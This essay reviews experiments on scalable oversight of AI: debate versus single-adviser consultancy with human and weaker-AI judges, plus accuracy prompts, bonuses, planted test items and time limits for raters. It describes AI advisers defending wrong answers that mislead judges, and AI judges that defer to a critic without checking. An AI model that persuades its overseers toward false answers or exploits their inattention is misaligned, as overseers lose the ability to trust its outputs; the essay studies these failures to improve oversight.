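In early experiments, people judged debates over questions about long stories that the debaters knew better than they did. Parrish and others (2022) found that one or two turns of argument did not help judges who had limited time to skim the story. Michael and others (2023) hid the story from the judges and allowed longer debates, and judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. Khan, Hughes and others (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found that judges became more accurate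 as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. Kenton and others (2024) used weaker AI models as judges and found that, when the judge could see the same material as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Few people care which answer wins when the question is about an unfamiliar story, so these experiments provide little evidence about motivated judges.

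For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) surveyed 650 Americans and chose 68 as judges based on their views about COVID-19. Half held mainstream scientific views, and half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. A judge read a claim, said whether it was true and how confident she was, and then went through three rounds with either one AI adviser (consultancy) or two (debate). She had to write a comment in every round before giving her final verdict. The advisers ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and could cite both reliable web pages and misinformation, but the judge could not consult the sources herself.

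The preprint gives the detailed results for people judging COVID-19 claims. The version published at NeurIPS adds climate claims and reports that debate outperformed consultancy by 4 to 10% across the two topics. The table shows the preprint's figures, each from 448 sessions. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a judge's confidence in her answer and the outcome, counted as 1 if she was right and 0 if she was wrong. Lower is better, and a judge who always says 50% scores 0.25.

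| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% | 0.272 | 0.231 |
| Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% | 0.266 | 0.335 |

Consultancy left judges' accuracy roughly unchanged and made them more overconfident. Debate improved accuracy and reduced overconfidence, though judges' final confidence was only a little more informative than always saying 50%.

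The comparison is not quite fair, because the debate judges were more practised and probably more diligent. All 68 judges did the consultancy sessions first, and Rahman and colleagues then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. These 51 started out only slightly more accurate, so they didn't know much more about COVID-19, but they may have made better use of what they heard. The selection matters most for the inattention account, because it removed the inattentive judges.

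Debate's advantage over consultancy was 15.2 percentage points for judges with mainstream views and 4.7 for sceptics. Sceptics seem to have gained less because consultancy had harmed them less. After consultancy, mainstream judges were, if anything, less accurate than sceptics, and after debate the two groups did about equally well, so the results don't suggest that sceptics resisted the evidence. The difference in debate's advantage between the groups was also too uncertain to rely on (p = 0.13).

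Equal accuracy doesn't mean the sceptics were unbiased either. Rahman and colleagues looked for claims that people might judge according to their existing beliefs, such as whether hydroxychloroquine consistently helps hospital patients. But one of their examples is the claim that flight allowed bats to evolve protection against viruses, and it isn't obvious which answer a sceptic would want. Where judges did have a preference, averaging accuracy over welcome and unwelcome answers could hide it, just as it hides the difference between Overseers A and B.

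### Resistance or deference?

In Rahman and colleagues' data, judges often changed their answer when a lone consultant disagreed with them. Judges who began with the wrong answer switched to the right one in 74.7% of cases when a correct consultant disagreed, and those who began with the right answer kept it in only 49.3% of cases when an incorrect consultant disagreed. This is evidence against the researchers' suggestion that disagreement from an adviser triggers resistance, which would make it hard for a lone consultant to change a judge's mind.

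Judges who at first disagreed with the consultant switched to its answer about 75% of the time when it was right and 51% of the time when it was wrong. If each switch counts as an acceptance, their sensitivity was about 0.65, which means they could tell good advice from bad to some extent. Their criterion was about −0.34, which means they leaned toward accepting the advice even though it contradicted what they had just said. If they had leaned toward resisting it, the criterion would have been positive.

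This looks more like the deference that Recchia and colleagues found among people questioning a model about law and medicine. Deference was less justified in Rahman's experiment, because the consultants were wrong half the time. The typical judge trusted the consultant too much, though some judges could still have been stubborn, and those who began with the right answer may have been surer of it.

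A debate judge can't defer in this way, which may account for much of debate's advantage over consultancy. This would also explain why the advantage didn't depend on the debaters finding errors of logic. Two AI models classified the advisers' methods. Both detected an appeal to conflicting evidence in 67% of debates, but an accusation of inconsistency or fallacy in only 7 or 8%. Conflicting evidence can expose a flaw, as the neighbouring states' figures would. But a judge who can't consult the sources has to decide which adviser's evidence to believe, and that takes more than a quick check.

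### Mistaken beliefs about unfamiliar subjects

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports the largest experiment on the role of people's prior beliefs in debate. It analysed 507 people's decisions about scientific and technological developments. Each participant saw only one debate or consultation, so nobody could learn from earlier ones.

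Participants first chose between two general statements, for example that people have built aircraft that can fly faster than sound or that they have not managed to do so reliably. They then chose between two specific statements and gave their confidence. In the aircraft example, the specific statements were that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and that it funded exploratory research and concluded that such flight was not viable. Someone who believed the false general statement would find the second specific statement more plausible. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 then debated for three rounds, each arguing for one of the specific statements in at most 100 words a turn, and participants chose again. In the consultancy condition, participants could question a single copy instead.

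Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain, among the 92 people who answered the same question before and after seeing a debate. Among the 80 who spoke to a consultant instead, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group started below chance, so part of its gain might have occurred if people had reconsidered the question without a debate. Its final accuracy was 9 percentage points higher than the consultancy group's, but the standard error was nearly 8 points, so this difference alone is weak evidence that debate leaves people more accurate.

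The changes of mind are more informative. Carro and colleagues report them as percentages of each group, from which we can calculate the numbers of people.

| Condition and general belief | Began wrong | Of these, corrected | Began right | Of these, misled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, correct belief | 18 | 6 | 29 | 2 |
| Debate, mistaken belief | 36 | 13 | 9 | 2 |
| Consultancy, correct belief | 19 | 10 | 29 | 11 |
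| Consultancy, mistaken belief | 20 | 6 | 12 | 7 |

Debate corrected 19 of the 54 people who began wrong (35%), no better than consultancy's 16 of 39 (41%). But debate misled only 4 of the 38 people who began right (11%), while consultancy misled 18 of 41 (44%). If keeping an answer counts as accepting it, people who saw a debate told right first answers from wrong ones with a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.9. For people who spoke to a consultant, it was about zero.

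When a consultant argues for the wrong answer, no one challenges it unless the participant does. In a debate, one AI always argues for the right answer, so a participant who already holds that answer will hear reasons to keep it. This protection would matter less with a consultant that argues for its own answer and is usually right, because it would mislead fewer people.

The table also allows a rough test of whether people defended their general beliefs. A wrong specific answer fitted the mistaken general belief and conflicted with the correct one, so if people had been protecting their beliefs, those with the mistaken belief should have been harder to correct. In the debates, 13 of 36 people with the mistaken belief (36%) switched to the right answer, compared with 6 of 18 with the correct belief (33%). The numbers are small, but they show no sign that people resisted correction to protect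 their general beliefs.

That is good news about mistaken beliefs but weaker evidence about motives. Carro and colleagues deliberately chose subjects on which people would have weak opinions, such as mirror-image molecules, exascale computers and planets outside the solar system. A person may wrongly think that nobody has photographed a black hole, but she probably won't mind learning otherwise. They explain that subjects on which people feel strongly often lack an agreed right answer, which would make the judges hard to score.

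In a larger sample from the same study, which included people who later discussed the question in groups, judges who were less sure before the debate gained about 4 percentage points more than those who were surer, but the difference was not statistically significant. If the difference is real, debate would help least with firmly held opinions, which people with strong motives often have. But firm opinions can also come from good evidence, and people who are already right can't improve.

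As in Rahman's experiment, the least attentive people had little chance to affect the results. Carro and colleagues recruited about 690 participants, then excluded those who failed an attention check or finished too quickly, and removed some others at random to balance the groups. Excluding inattentive people makes sense when testing whether arguments change minds, but it means the gains were measured among people who had read the debate.

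### Checking an objection or taking it on trust

Experiments with AI judges show more clearly what happens when a judge doesn't check. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model, the proposer, solved a programming or logic problem and defended its answer. A copy of that model, the critic, decided whether it agreed and explained why. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was right. The consultancy condition had no critic, but the proposer still defended the answer it had chosen, which made the comparison fairer than one in which consultants must argue for wrong answers half the time.

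Elasky and colleagues tried five pairs of models. They also reviewed transcripts in which the judge reached the right verdict and recorded how often it had worked through the problem itself rather than summarising what the others wrote. The last column of the table shows debate's gain in macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights right and wrong answers equally.

| Stronger model and judge | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate | Gain from debate |
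|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 99% | 98% | 14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 88% | 91% | 14.0 points |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 82% | 31% | 1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 67% | 53% | −0.2 points |

Debate helped in the three pairs whose judges kept checking. The gain for the first pair fell to 7.3 points with simpler instructions, but remained clear. In all three pairs, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often than under consultancy, and rejected right ones about as often. This is the more useful kind of improvement for a company training a model, because accepting a wrong answer rewards the model for bad work.

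In the other two pairs, the judges checked less once a critic had spoken. An objection gives a judge something specific to verify, but the judge can also simply report the critic's opinion. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky et al.) describes an example of each.

In the first, the task was to build a tree (a branching diagram) whose branch sizes add up to a given number. The proposer's program allowed some totals that no tree could have. Without a critic, the judge reran the supplied examples and accepted the program. The critic pointed out that a tree with three nodes must have a total of at least five, so a total of three is impossible. The judge then worked out the minimum for itself, traced what the program would do and rejected it.

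In the second example, a program gave the wrong output when its input was zero, and the critic pointed this out. The judge wrote out a table of checks that included a special rule for zero, which the program did not have, and rejected the objection with high confidence. The critic had done all that an opponent needs to do under the inattention account, but the judge was still wrong because it had not looked at the code.

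Failure to check may not fully explain the results. In both unsuccessful pairs, the critic was also no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, so the judge had little to gain from listening. Five pairs are too few to separate the two causes. People may not behave like these models, but it is at least plausible that a tired rater who sees an objection and a confident reply would pick whichever sounded better without reading the figures.

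Later rounds of argument rarely changed the verdict. In the three successful pairs, judges who saw only the answer and the critic's opening statement agreed with judges of the full debate in 94 to 99% of cases. A short critique would suit an inattentive judge, who is unlikely to read a long exchange. But the critics in this experiment were allowed to agree with the proposer, and when they erred, they mostly failed to object rather than inventing objections. Replies would matter more if the critic were trying to mislead, because the honest side would need a chance to answer.

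The debate format can also mislead a judge when both sides are wrong. In an earlier experiment on programming tasks, Elasky and Nakasako had two models each propose and defend a solution. When both solutions were wrong, the AI judge gave the correct verdict 11% of the time after a debate and 62% after consultancy. They think the judge saw two confident opponents and concluded that one must be right. A human judge who wanted a quick answer might well do the same, particularly if she was told to pick a winner.

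### Which failure does debate reduce?

The human judges in these experiments often went wrong because they lacked a fact or believed an adviser assigned to defend a falsehood. Debate has been shown to reduce the second error by ensuring that someone argues for the right answer, and it corrects a fair number of weakly held mistaken beliefs. This evidence doesn't extend to every way of showing people both sides, since reading a model's arguments for both answers made no clear difference to accuracy in Recchia's experiment.

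These results fit the inattention account better than the motivation account, but they don't establish that debate works on lazy judges. Hearing an objection helps both a person who hasn't thought of it and one who hasn't bothered to look for it, as long as they then consider it. The human studies mainly kept people who would consider it. The AI judges that skipped the checking didn't benefit from debate. Debate can reduce the effort needed to reach a correct verdict, but the judge still has to put in some effort.

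We don't know whether debate reduces motivated error. Carro and colleagues suspect that it helps most when it gives a judge information she lacks, and less when it has to change a belief she already holds. One of their AI judges, instructed to hold mistaken beliefs, became slightly less accurate after debates, but following an instruction to believe something is a poor substitute for wanting it to be true. Rahman's sceptics are the closest thing to a test in people, but their accuracy doesn't show whether they judged welcome and unwelcome claims by the same standard.

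A rater who supports the minimum-wage law might concede the point about the neighbouring states as soon as an opponent raised it. Or she might accept the first system's reply that those states were never comparable, because she wanted a reason to think so. Under consultancy, she would have had to come up with that reason herself.

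## Do reminders to be accurate, or payment for accuracy, improve judgement?

Even in a debate, the judge has to think about the objection she hears. A company could encourage this cheaply by reminding raters to consider whether an answer is true, or by paying them extra for being right. A reminder should help someone who cares about the truth but is thinking about something else. Payment should help someone who doesn't care enough, either because checking is tedious or because she prefers a different conclusion. Psychologists have tested both on people reading news.

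### How a reminder could work

People often say they would share false headlines, even when they could recognise them as false if asked. Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy*, attribute this to limited attention. Someone scrolling past jokes, family photos and like counts may not think about accuracy, even if she would never knowingly share a falsehood.

They express the idea as a formula. With only two considerations, the benefit U that a person expects from sharing a headline is

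U = −a₁b₁F + a₂b₂C

Here F is how false the headline is and C is how well it suits her politics. The terms b₁ and b₂ are how much she cares about accuracy and politics, and each a is 1 if she has that consideration in mind and 0 if she doesn't. Suppose a headline is false and suits her politics, so F and C are both 1, and that b₁ is 3 and b₂ is 2. If she thinks only about politics, U is 2 and she will probably share the headline, but if she also thinks about accuracy, U is −1 and she probably won't.

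An accuracy prompt is a brief cue that draws a person's attention to whether something is true. In the formula, it changes a₁ from 0 to 1. It would have less effect on someone who cared more about her side than about the truth. If b₁ were only 1, U would still be positive even when she was thinking about accuracy. So if prompts work, many people must already have cared enough about accuracy.

A reminder to be accurate is usually a single question. In *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media* (2020), Pennycook and others showed some participants a headline unrelated to the pandemic and asked, "To the best of your knowledge, is the above headline accurate?" All participants then rated, on a six-point scale, how likely they would be to share each of 15 true and 15 false headlines about COVID-19. The question nearly tripled sharing discernment, which is the average rating for true headlines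 minus the average for false ones.

Pennycook and others published similar experiments with political headlines in *Nature* in 2021. In three of them, each with between 1,158 and 1,286 participants, people who first judged the accuracy of a neutral headline were more discerning about what they would share. Pennycook and Rand report that asking how funny a headline was had no such effect. The accuracy prompt also didn't change how important participants said accuracy was to them, which suggests that it changed their attention rather than their values. When the researchers fitted the formula to the data, they estimated that the average participant cared at least as much about avoiding falsehoods as about sharing congenial news, but often failed to think about accuracy.

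The team also tried the prompt on Twitter users who had shared articles from Breitbart or Infowars, two highly partisan right-wing websites. Automated accounts sent these users a private message asking them to judge a neutral headline, and the researchers randomised the date of each message. Few users replied, but in the following 24 hours those who received the message shared news from more trustworthy sources. This is evidence that the effect exists outside surveys, although the researchers measured the quality of the outlets and not the truth of each story.

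### How 10% and 72% describe the same effect

In *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach*, Pennycook and Rand (2022) pooled all 20 experiments on accuracy prompts that their group ran between 2017 and 2020, with 26,863 participants. Prompts reduced people's intentions to share false headlines by 10% and increased the gap between their intentions to share true and false headlines (sharing discernment) by 72%. The table shows average sharing intentions, from 0 (extremely unlikely) to 1 (extremely likely).

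| | No prompt | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| False headlines | 0.341 | 0.309 |
| True headlines | 0.396 | 0.404 |
| Difference (sharing discernment) | 0.055 | 0.095 |

The prompt reduced intentions to share false headlines by about 0.03, roughly a tenth of the starting value of 0.341. It widened the gap between intentions to share true and false headlines by 0.04, nearly three quarters of the starting gap of 0.055. The proportional change in the gap is larger mainly because people hardly distinguished true headlines from false ones to begin with. If we treat the ratings as probabilities, and half of the headlines a person sees are false, the prompt reduces the proportion of false headlines among those she shares from 46% to 43%.

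Eight of the experiments checked whether participants were paying attention. About a third of those participants failed most of the checks, and the prompt had no detectable effect on them. The checks came after the prompt, which makes the comparison less reliable, but the result is unsurprising, since someone who skims a survey will presumably skim the prompt too. Participants with higher CRT scores also gained more from the prompt. So a prompt seems to help people who are engaged with a task but not thinking about truth. A rater who rushes through the whole job is lazy in a different way, and these results give little reason to expect a reminder to help her.

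The prompt also relies on people's existing ability to recognise false claims. It reduced sharing most for the headlines that other people had rated least plausible (the correlation between a headline's perceived accuracy and the effect of the prompt was 0.77). Pennycook and Rand accept that prompts won't help people who can't tell which claims are false. A prompt therefore wouldn't help a rater who finds the minimum-wage reply plausible.

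Stronger prompts improved discernment more. Judging a single headline raised it by 60%, while repeating that task or combining it with other prompts roughly doubled it. The effect didn't fade significantly over the 20 to 30 headlines of a typical session, but a rater might see the same reminder every day for months. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a 2025 consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, warns that nudges appear to lose their effect as people see them more often.

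### A weaker replication and a dispute about conservatives

Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden (2021), in *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?*, repeated the COVID-19 experiment with newer headlines. The prompt had no detectable effect among their first 701 participants (p = 0.67), so, as their plan required, they recruited another 882. In the combined sample of 1,583, discernment was 1.4 times as high with the prompt as without it, and the effect was about half as large as in the original experiment.

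Even this result is fragile. The p-value of 0.017 doesn't account for the data having been tested twice, and a Bayesian analysis found the data only 1.7 times as likely with an effect of the prompt as without one. The prompt also acted differently in the two experiments, making people more willing to share true headlines in the original and less willing to share false ones in the replication. Roozenbeek speculated in the Association for Psychological Science's *A ‘Nudge’ May Not Be Enough to Counter Fake News Online* that the effect may decay and may depend on people's politics.

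In a 2022 letter, Rathje, Roozenbeek and others argued that accuracy prompts have little to no effect on US conservatives. But in Pennycook and Rand's meta-analysis, the effect of the prompts did not differ significantly by party in the samples that best resembled the US population. Among Mechanical Turk workers, the prompts helped Republicans, but less than they helped Democrats.

The two camps then ran an adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who disagree settle on the tests before they see the results. *On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines* (2024), by Cameron Martel and others, pooled 21 experiments with 27,828 participants and analysed them in 70 ways, varying who counted as a conservative, whom to exclude and which prompts to include. Prompts improved discernment among Republicans or conservatives in all 70 analyses, but the effect depended significantly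 on politics in half of them. The effect was stronger among Democrats for single-headline prompts, which one team had regarded as the critical test.

The result rules out the strong claim that prompts don't work for conservatives, but the teams still didn't agree on whether the effect is truly smaller for them. Partisan motives could explain a smaller effect, but so could beliefs, because a reminder can't help someone who sincerely believes a false headline. The consensus statement describes an experiment in 16 countries in which prompts worked in some places but not in those where people believed more misinformation.

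Pit (2025), in *Accuracy prompts increase discrimination ability in news sharing*, reanalysed the data from those 16 countries with signal detection theory, which shows a prompt's effect on bias more directly. Without a prompt, people's sensitivity to whether headlines were true when deciding what to share was 0.73. The prompt raised it by 0.11 and made people slightly less willing to share headlines overall. People shared more headlines that matched their attitudes to COVID-19 vaccines, and were worse at telling true from false among them. The prompt did not measurably change either tendency.

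This conflicts somewhat with the meta-analysis, in which prompts increased discernment more for congenial headlines than for uncongenial ones. Pennycook and Rand think that happened because people share more congenial headlines in the first place, so there is more sharing to prevent. Pit's method accounts better for such differences in starting level. On her figures, a prompt would help Overseer A slightly and leave Overseer B's bias unchanged.

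### Paying people to be right

*Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information* (Rathje, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2023) reports four experiments with 3,364 Americans that tested payment for accuracy. The experiments asked people directly whether headlines were accurate, which most research on prompts does not do. Participants judged 16 headlines, four for each combination of true or false and Democratic or Republican slant. Half of the 462 people in the first experiment could earn a 50-cent bonus for 13 correct answers or a dollar for 15.

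The bonus raised the average score from 10.4 to 11.0 out of 16. The researchers measured partisan bias as the number of congenial headlines a person accepted minus the number of uncongenial ones, and it fell 31%, from 1.91 to 1.31.

Nearly all of the change came from true headlines that didn't suit participants' side. Unpaid participants accepted 38% of these, and paid participants accepted 52%. The published averages imply that acceptance of false headlines that suited their side fell only from about 32% to 30%. Without payment, participants were therefore almost as likely to believe these false headlines as the true ones that didn't suit their side. Across all four experiments, payment increased belief in each of the eight true headlines but didn't reduce belief in any of the false ones.

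In oversight, payment might therefore stop raters from rejecting right answers they dislike, which the pooled headline data suggested was the more persistent problem among reflective people. Debate corrected a different error among the AI judges, making them less likely to accept wrong answers.

In the second experiment, with 998 people, Rathje and colleagues paid some participants to predict which headlines members of their own party would like before judging the headlines' accuracy. Average scores were 10.0 with no payment, 11.0 with payment for accuracy, 9.8 with payment for predicting the party's tastes and 10.4 with both. The difference between 10.0 and 9.8 could be chance, but across the whole experiment, thinking about the party's tastes lowered accuracy and removed more than half of the gain from paying for correct answers. It did not increase partisan bias, so it seems to have distracted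 people rather than made them more loyal.

A rating form might distract a rater in a similar way if it asks how much users would enjoy a reply before asking whether the reply is correct. The company could ask about correctness first, or give the two questions to different people.

An appeal to accuracy without payment also led people to accept more true uncongenial headlines. In the fourth experiment, some participants read a short text saying that most people value accuracy and that sharing falsehoods harms a person's reputation. It also asked them to be accurate and promised feedback on their answers. They accepted 44% of the true uncongenial headlines, compared with 35% in the control group and 49% among those with a bonus. The text had no significant effect on overall accuracy or partisan bias, although the experiment may have been too small to detect one.

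Rathje and colleagues also report that payment closed 52% of the accuracy gap between conservatives and liberals. That figure compares paid conservatives, who averaged 10.1 correct answers, with unpaid liberals, who averaged 10.9. But liberals also improved with payment. If scores vary about equally within each group, paid liberals would average roughly 11.4, and payment would have reduced the gap by only about a fifth.

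### What the money says about motive

Rathje and colleagues found that offering partisans a dollar for accuracy changed their answers. They reason that this would not have happened if partisans disagreed only because they had different knowledge, so they conclude that a substantial part of the disagreement comes from motivation. This is good evidence against explaining the whole partisan gap by prior beliefs, because offering a bonus doesn't give anyone new political knowledge.

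But lacking the motivation to be accurate is different from wanting to reach a particular conclusion. Someone bored by a survey may reject the other side's headlines because that is the quickest way to answer. Payment gives her a reason to stop and think, and she then notices that some are probably true. Paid participants did spend slightly longer on each headline. Inattention could therefore explain much of the result, even though the inattention came from a lack of motivation in the everyday sense.

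The experiments don't test motivated System 2 reasoning either, the hypothesis that people use extra thinking to support the conclusion they want. A bonus makes people think harder, but it also makes them care more about being right, so bias could fall even if the hypothesis is true. A test would need to increase effort without increasing the reward for accuracy.

Payment may also have changed what people said more than what they believed. Unpaid partisans might have given answers they didn't believe to support their side, and paid ones might have guessed how the fact-checkers would answer. Rathje and colleagues reply that the unpaid appeal to accuracy had a similar though smaller effect, and that few participants reported giving answers they didn't believe. A company could accept some insincerity if the verdicts improved. Guessing the official answer is a more serious problem, because it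 can't help with questions the company can't already answer.

About 70% of the partisan gap remained after payment. What remained could reflect prior beliefs, or motives too strong for a dollar to outweigh. Payment also doesn't always help. Rathje and colleagues cite an earlier study in which payment increased belief in false news. In Recchia's experiments with AI answers, bonuses made no clear difference, perhaps because a bonus doesn't give people knowledge they lack.

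### Using partisanship instead of fighting it

Another approach is to use people's loyalty to their group. In *The Misleading count*, Pretus, Javeed and colleagues (2024) showed voters fictitious social media posts attributed to leaders of the party they supported, all containing inaccurate claims. Some posts displayed a count of people who had tagged them as misleading, next to the number of likes. The researchers told half of the participants that the tags came from fellow supporters of their party, and the other half that they came from users in general.

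Across three experiments, with 1,709 people in the US and 804 in the UK, showing a count of tags from fellow partisans reduced the number of people likely to share a post by about 25%, and a count from general users reduced it by 12%. An accuracy prompt placed on the post itself reduced it by 5%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The count worked at least as well for people who identified most strongly with their party or its leader. In the UK, it made no difference whose tags were counted.

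American partisans responded more when the warning came from their own side, which looks like motivation but could also be sensible inference. Supporters of a party have little reason to call its leaders' posts misleading unless they are, so a warning from them is stronger evidence than one from a crowd that also includes opponents.

Since every post was false, we can't tell from the experiments whether the count made people more discerning. It might have discouraged them just as much from sharing true posts that others had tagged. Similarly, if a company showed raters a count of their colleagues' objections, the count would improve verdicts when the colleagues were right and worsen them when the colleagues were wrong, and raters would contribute less of their own judgement.

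### Raters are already being asked what is true

When accuracy prompts work, they work on people who aren't already thinking about accuracy. A rater whose form asks "Is this answer correct?" has already been prompted. In the COVID-19 research by Pennycook and others, participants were much better at telling true headlines from false ones when asked about accuracy than when asked about sharing. A 2026 study of Chinese readers, *Hedging, ambiguity, and the rejection of misinformation*, had participants judge each claim before saying whether they would share it, and notes that this order may have made them more attentive to accuracy.

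A reminder may still help when the question doesn't mention accuracy. Many raters are asked which of two replies is better, and they may be thinking about tone, length or layout. They are then more like people deciding what to share, who could recognise a falsehood but aren't looking for it. Adding a question about correctness would probably help these raters, although these experiments did not test it.

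In *Trust issues*, Brown and Gummerum (2025) ran the closest test of whether a prompt affects trust. They recruited 375 people aged 11 to 20 in England and had about half of them judge ten science headlines as real or fake, with feedback after each. Everyone then read two pairs of web pages on subjects such as octopus intelligence. One page in each pair contained four spelling mistakes or four factual errors. Participants answered questions on which the pages disagreed, so their answers showed which page they trusted.

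The prompt had no significant effect on these choices (p = 0.12). It may have helped a little, since older participants' average score for pages with factual errors was 2.58 out of 4 with the prompt and 2.36 without it, where guessing would give 2. But participants found fewer than half of the errors even when the researchers told them to look, so many could not have used the errors to decide whom to trust. Over 60% didn't mention accuracy when they explained their choices.

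Calvillo and Smelter (2020), in *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure*, found that thinking about truth can affect later judgements. Their 575 participants first rated headlines for either interest or truthfulness, then rated the accuracy of those headlines and some new ones. People who had rated interest found the repeated headlines more accurate than the new ones, while people who had rated truthfulness did not. This suggests another reason to ask about correctness early, since a rater who first edits a reply for style may find its claims more believable when she later checks them. The accuracy focus didn't make people neutral, though. Participants in the second experiment still favoured headlines that fit their views, and more analytic participants did so more strongly.

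### Planting items with known answers

A company can mix replies it has already checked into raters' ordinary work and pay for accuracy on those replies, provided that raters can't tell which they are. This gives raters a stronger reason to read carefully than a reminder does, because skimming can reduce their pay.

The effect of penalizing raters for missing planted flaws depends on how many flaws are planted and how large the penalty is. Suppose a rater earns $15 an hour and can skim a reply in two minutes or check it properly in ten. If she is paid by the reply, the extra eight minutes cost her $2 in lost earnings. Suppose also that skimming misses 80% of flaws, checking finds them all, and 5% of her replies contain a planted flaw. Each time she skims a reply, she has a 0.05 × 0.8 = 4% chance of missing a planted flaw. A rater who cared only about money would check everything if the penalty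 for a miss were more than $2/0.04, or $50. If the company planted flaws in 20% of her replies, that threshold would fall to $12.50, but she would spend much more of her time on replies the company had already checked. Paying her by the hour and allowing ten minutes for each reply would remove most of the reason to skim.

Overseers can also learn from planted items. Pennycook and Rand report that people's discernment in sharing doubled after they judged four headlines and learned whether they had been right. In the coding experiment, programmers caught more hidden faults after seeing how their earlier programs had performed.

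A test can expose motivated raters only if its items vary in slant as well as correctness. The headlines Rathje and colleagues used are a good example, because they included equal numbers of true and false items favouring each side. The researchers chose headlines that Democrats and Republicans had rated differently in an earlier survey, and a company could select its items in the same way. To test staff who want a model to be ready for release, it could plant sound and faulty analyses of safety tests, with half of each kind making the model look safe and half making it look dangerous.

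Flawed replies catch raters who approve carelessly, but if the company planted only those, a rater could pass the test by rejecting everything. The company would also miss the error that payment changed most in Rathje's experiments, which was rejecting unwelcome truths. Sixteen balanced items per person were enough to measure the average lean of a few hundred people, but measuring one rater's lean would take far more items.

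The more serious limit is that a company can plant only questions it can already answer. A rater who is careful and even-handed on those may still be unable to judge the harder questions that scalable oversight is for. If the planted questions are recognisably easier, she may also check the harder ones less carefully, because she will have learned when checking is rewarded.

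## Does more time to think correct overseers or entrench them?

Planted items and hourly pay might persuade raters to spend longer on each reply, but the two accounts disagree most sharply about what the extra time would do. If the problem is inattention, more thinking should raise a rater's sensitivity for both congenial and uncongenial claims. If the problem is motivated System 2 reasoning, more thinking should push her criteria for the two kinds of claim further apart.

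Kahan compared people who already differed in skill or habit. A more direct test is to prevent randomly chosen people from deliberating and see how their answers change.

### Headlines judged in seven seconds

In *Fake news, fast and slow*, Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020) recruited 1,012 Mechanical Turk workers and showed most of them 16 political headlines twice each. The first time, participants had seven seconds to decide whether the headline accurately described a real event. They also had to remember a pattern of five dots, which occupied the working memory that deliberate thought requires. The headline then reappeared with no time limit and no dots, and participants could change their answer. A separate group judged each headline once, at their own pace.

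On the second look, participants believed fewer of the false headlines and about as many of the true ones. They favoured headlines that suited their politics by the same amount both times. Thinking therefore corrected mistakes about both kinds of headline, as the inattention account predicts. In a preliminary test, 623 people showed the same improvement on non-political headlines.

The group that answered only once gave a slightly more encouraging result. This group believed fewer false headlines of either slant than people did in their hurried answers, and accepted more true headlines that went against their side. In the pooled headline data, rejecting unwelcome truths was the error reflective people were slowest to give up, so evidence that time reduces it would be useful. But Bago and colleagues had not planned this comparison, and the difference between congenial and uncongenial headlines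 was only just statistically significant (p = 0.035).

*Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* (Sultan and others, 2022) tested a time limit without the memory task. The study paid 760 Americans five pence for each headline they judged correctly, and gave half of them only six seconds per headline. Participants judged 69.6% of headlines correctly with the limit and 72.7% without it. Their sensitivity, which measures how well they told true headlines from false ones, was 1.17 with the limit and 1.44 without it. The limit had no clear effect on their general readiness to say "true", or on their extra readiness to say it about headlines that suited their politics. Sensitivity improved by similar amounts for headlines of both slants. On these figures, more time would help Overseer A but leave Overseer B as biased as before.

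One detail fits Kahan's view. Among people with unlimited time, the more analytic ones leaned further towards their own side, while among hurried people there was no clear sign of this. We would expect this pattern if people need time to build a case for the answer they want. However, the difference between the two groups was too uncertain to show that time was responsible.

These experiments involve very little thinking. When Sultan and others ran a pilot without a time limit, people typically answered in 6.9 seconds, so the six-second limit took away about a second. A gain of three percentage points is respectable for one extra second, but it is weak evidence of how much a rater would gain by spending ten minutes instead of two on a four-paragraph reply.

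### Telling people to reason

Telling raters to think carefully would be cheaper than paying for more of their time. Martel and colleagues tested such instructions in four experiments with 3,884 people. They told some participants to rely on reason when judging headlines and others to rely on emotion. In three of the experiments, a control group received neither instruction.

People told to rely on emotion believed false headlines about 10% more than the control group, counting the bottom of the belief scale as zero. People told to rely on reason did no better than the control group. Neither result clearly depended on whether the headlines fit people's existing views.

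The instruction to reason may have failed because most people in the control group already thought they were reasoning. They rated their use of reason at 3.90 out of 5, compared with 4.14 among people told to use it. Raters would probably also think they were already reasoning. In the one experiment that recruited through Lucid, participants followed the instructions less closely, and even the instruction to rely on emotion made no difference.

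### When thinking leads back to a prior belief

A made-up headline often contains something absurd that a few seconds' thought will expose. Arguments are closer to what an overseer reads, and thinking affects how people judge them differently. Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2023), in *Reasoning about climate change*, gave Americans six paragraph-long arguments, three for and three against the view that people are warming the planet. Some participants had to say how much they agreed within 28 seconds while remembering a pattern of dots, and others had neither constraint. They also asked participants what they believed about climate change, to separate the influence of those beliefs from that of party loyalty.

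More thought entrenched participants in what they already believed about the climate rather than in their party's position. When they were free to think, people who accepted the scientific consensus rated arguments for it more favourably, and sceptics rated them less favourably. Once the researchers accounted for these prior beliefs, thinking did not increase the influence of party.

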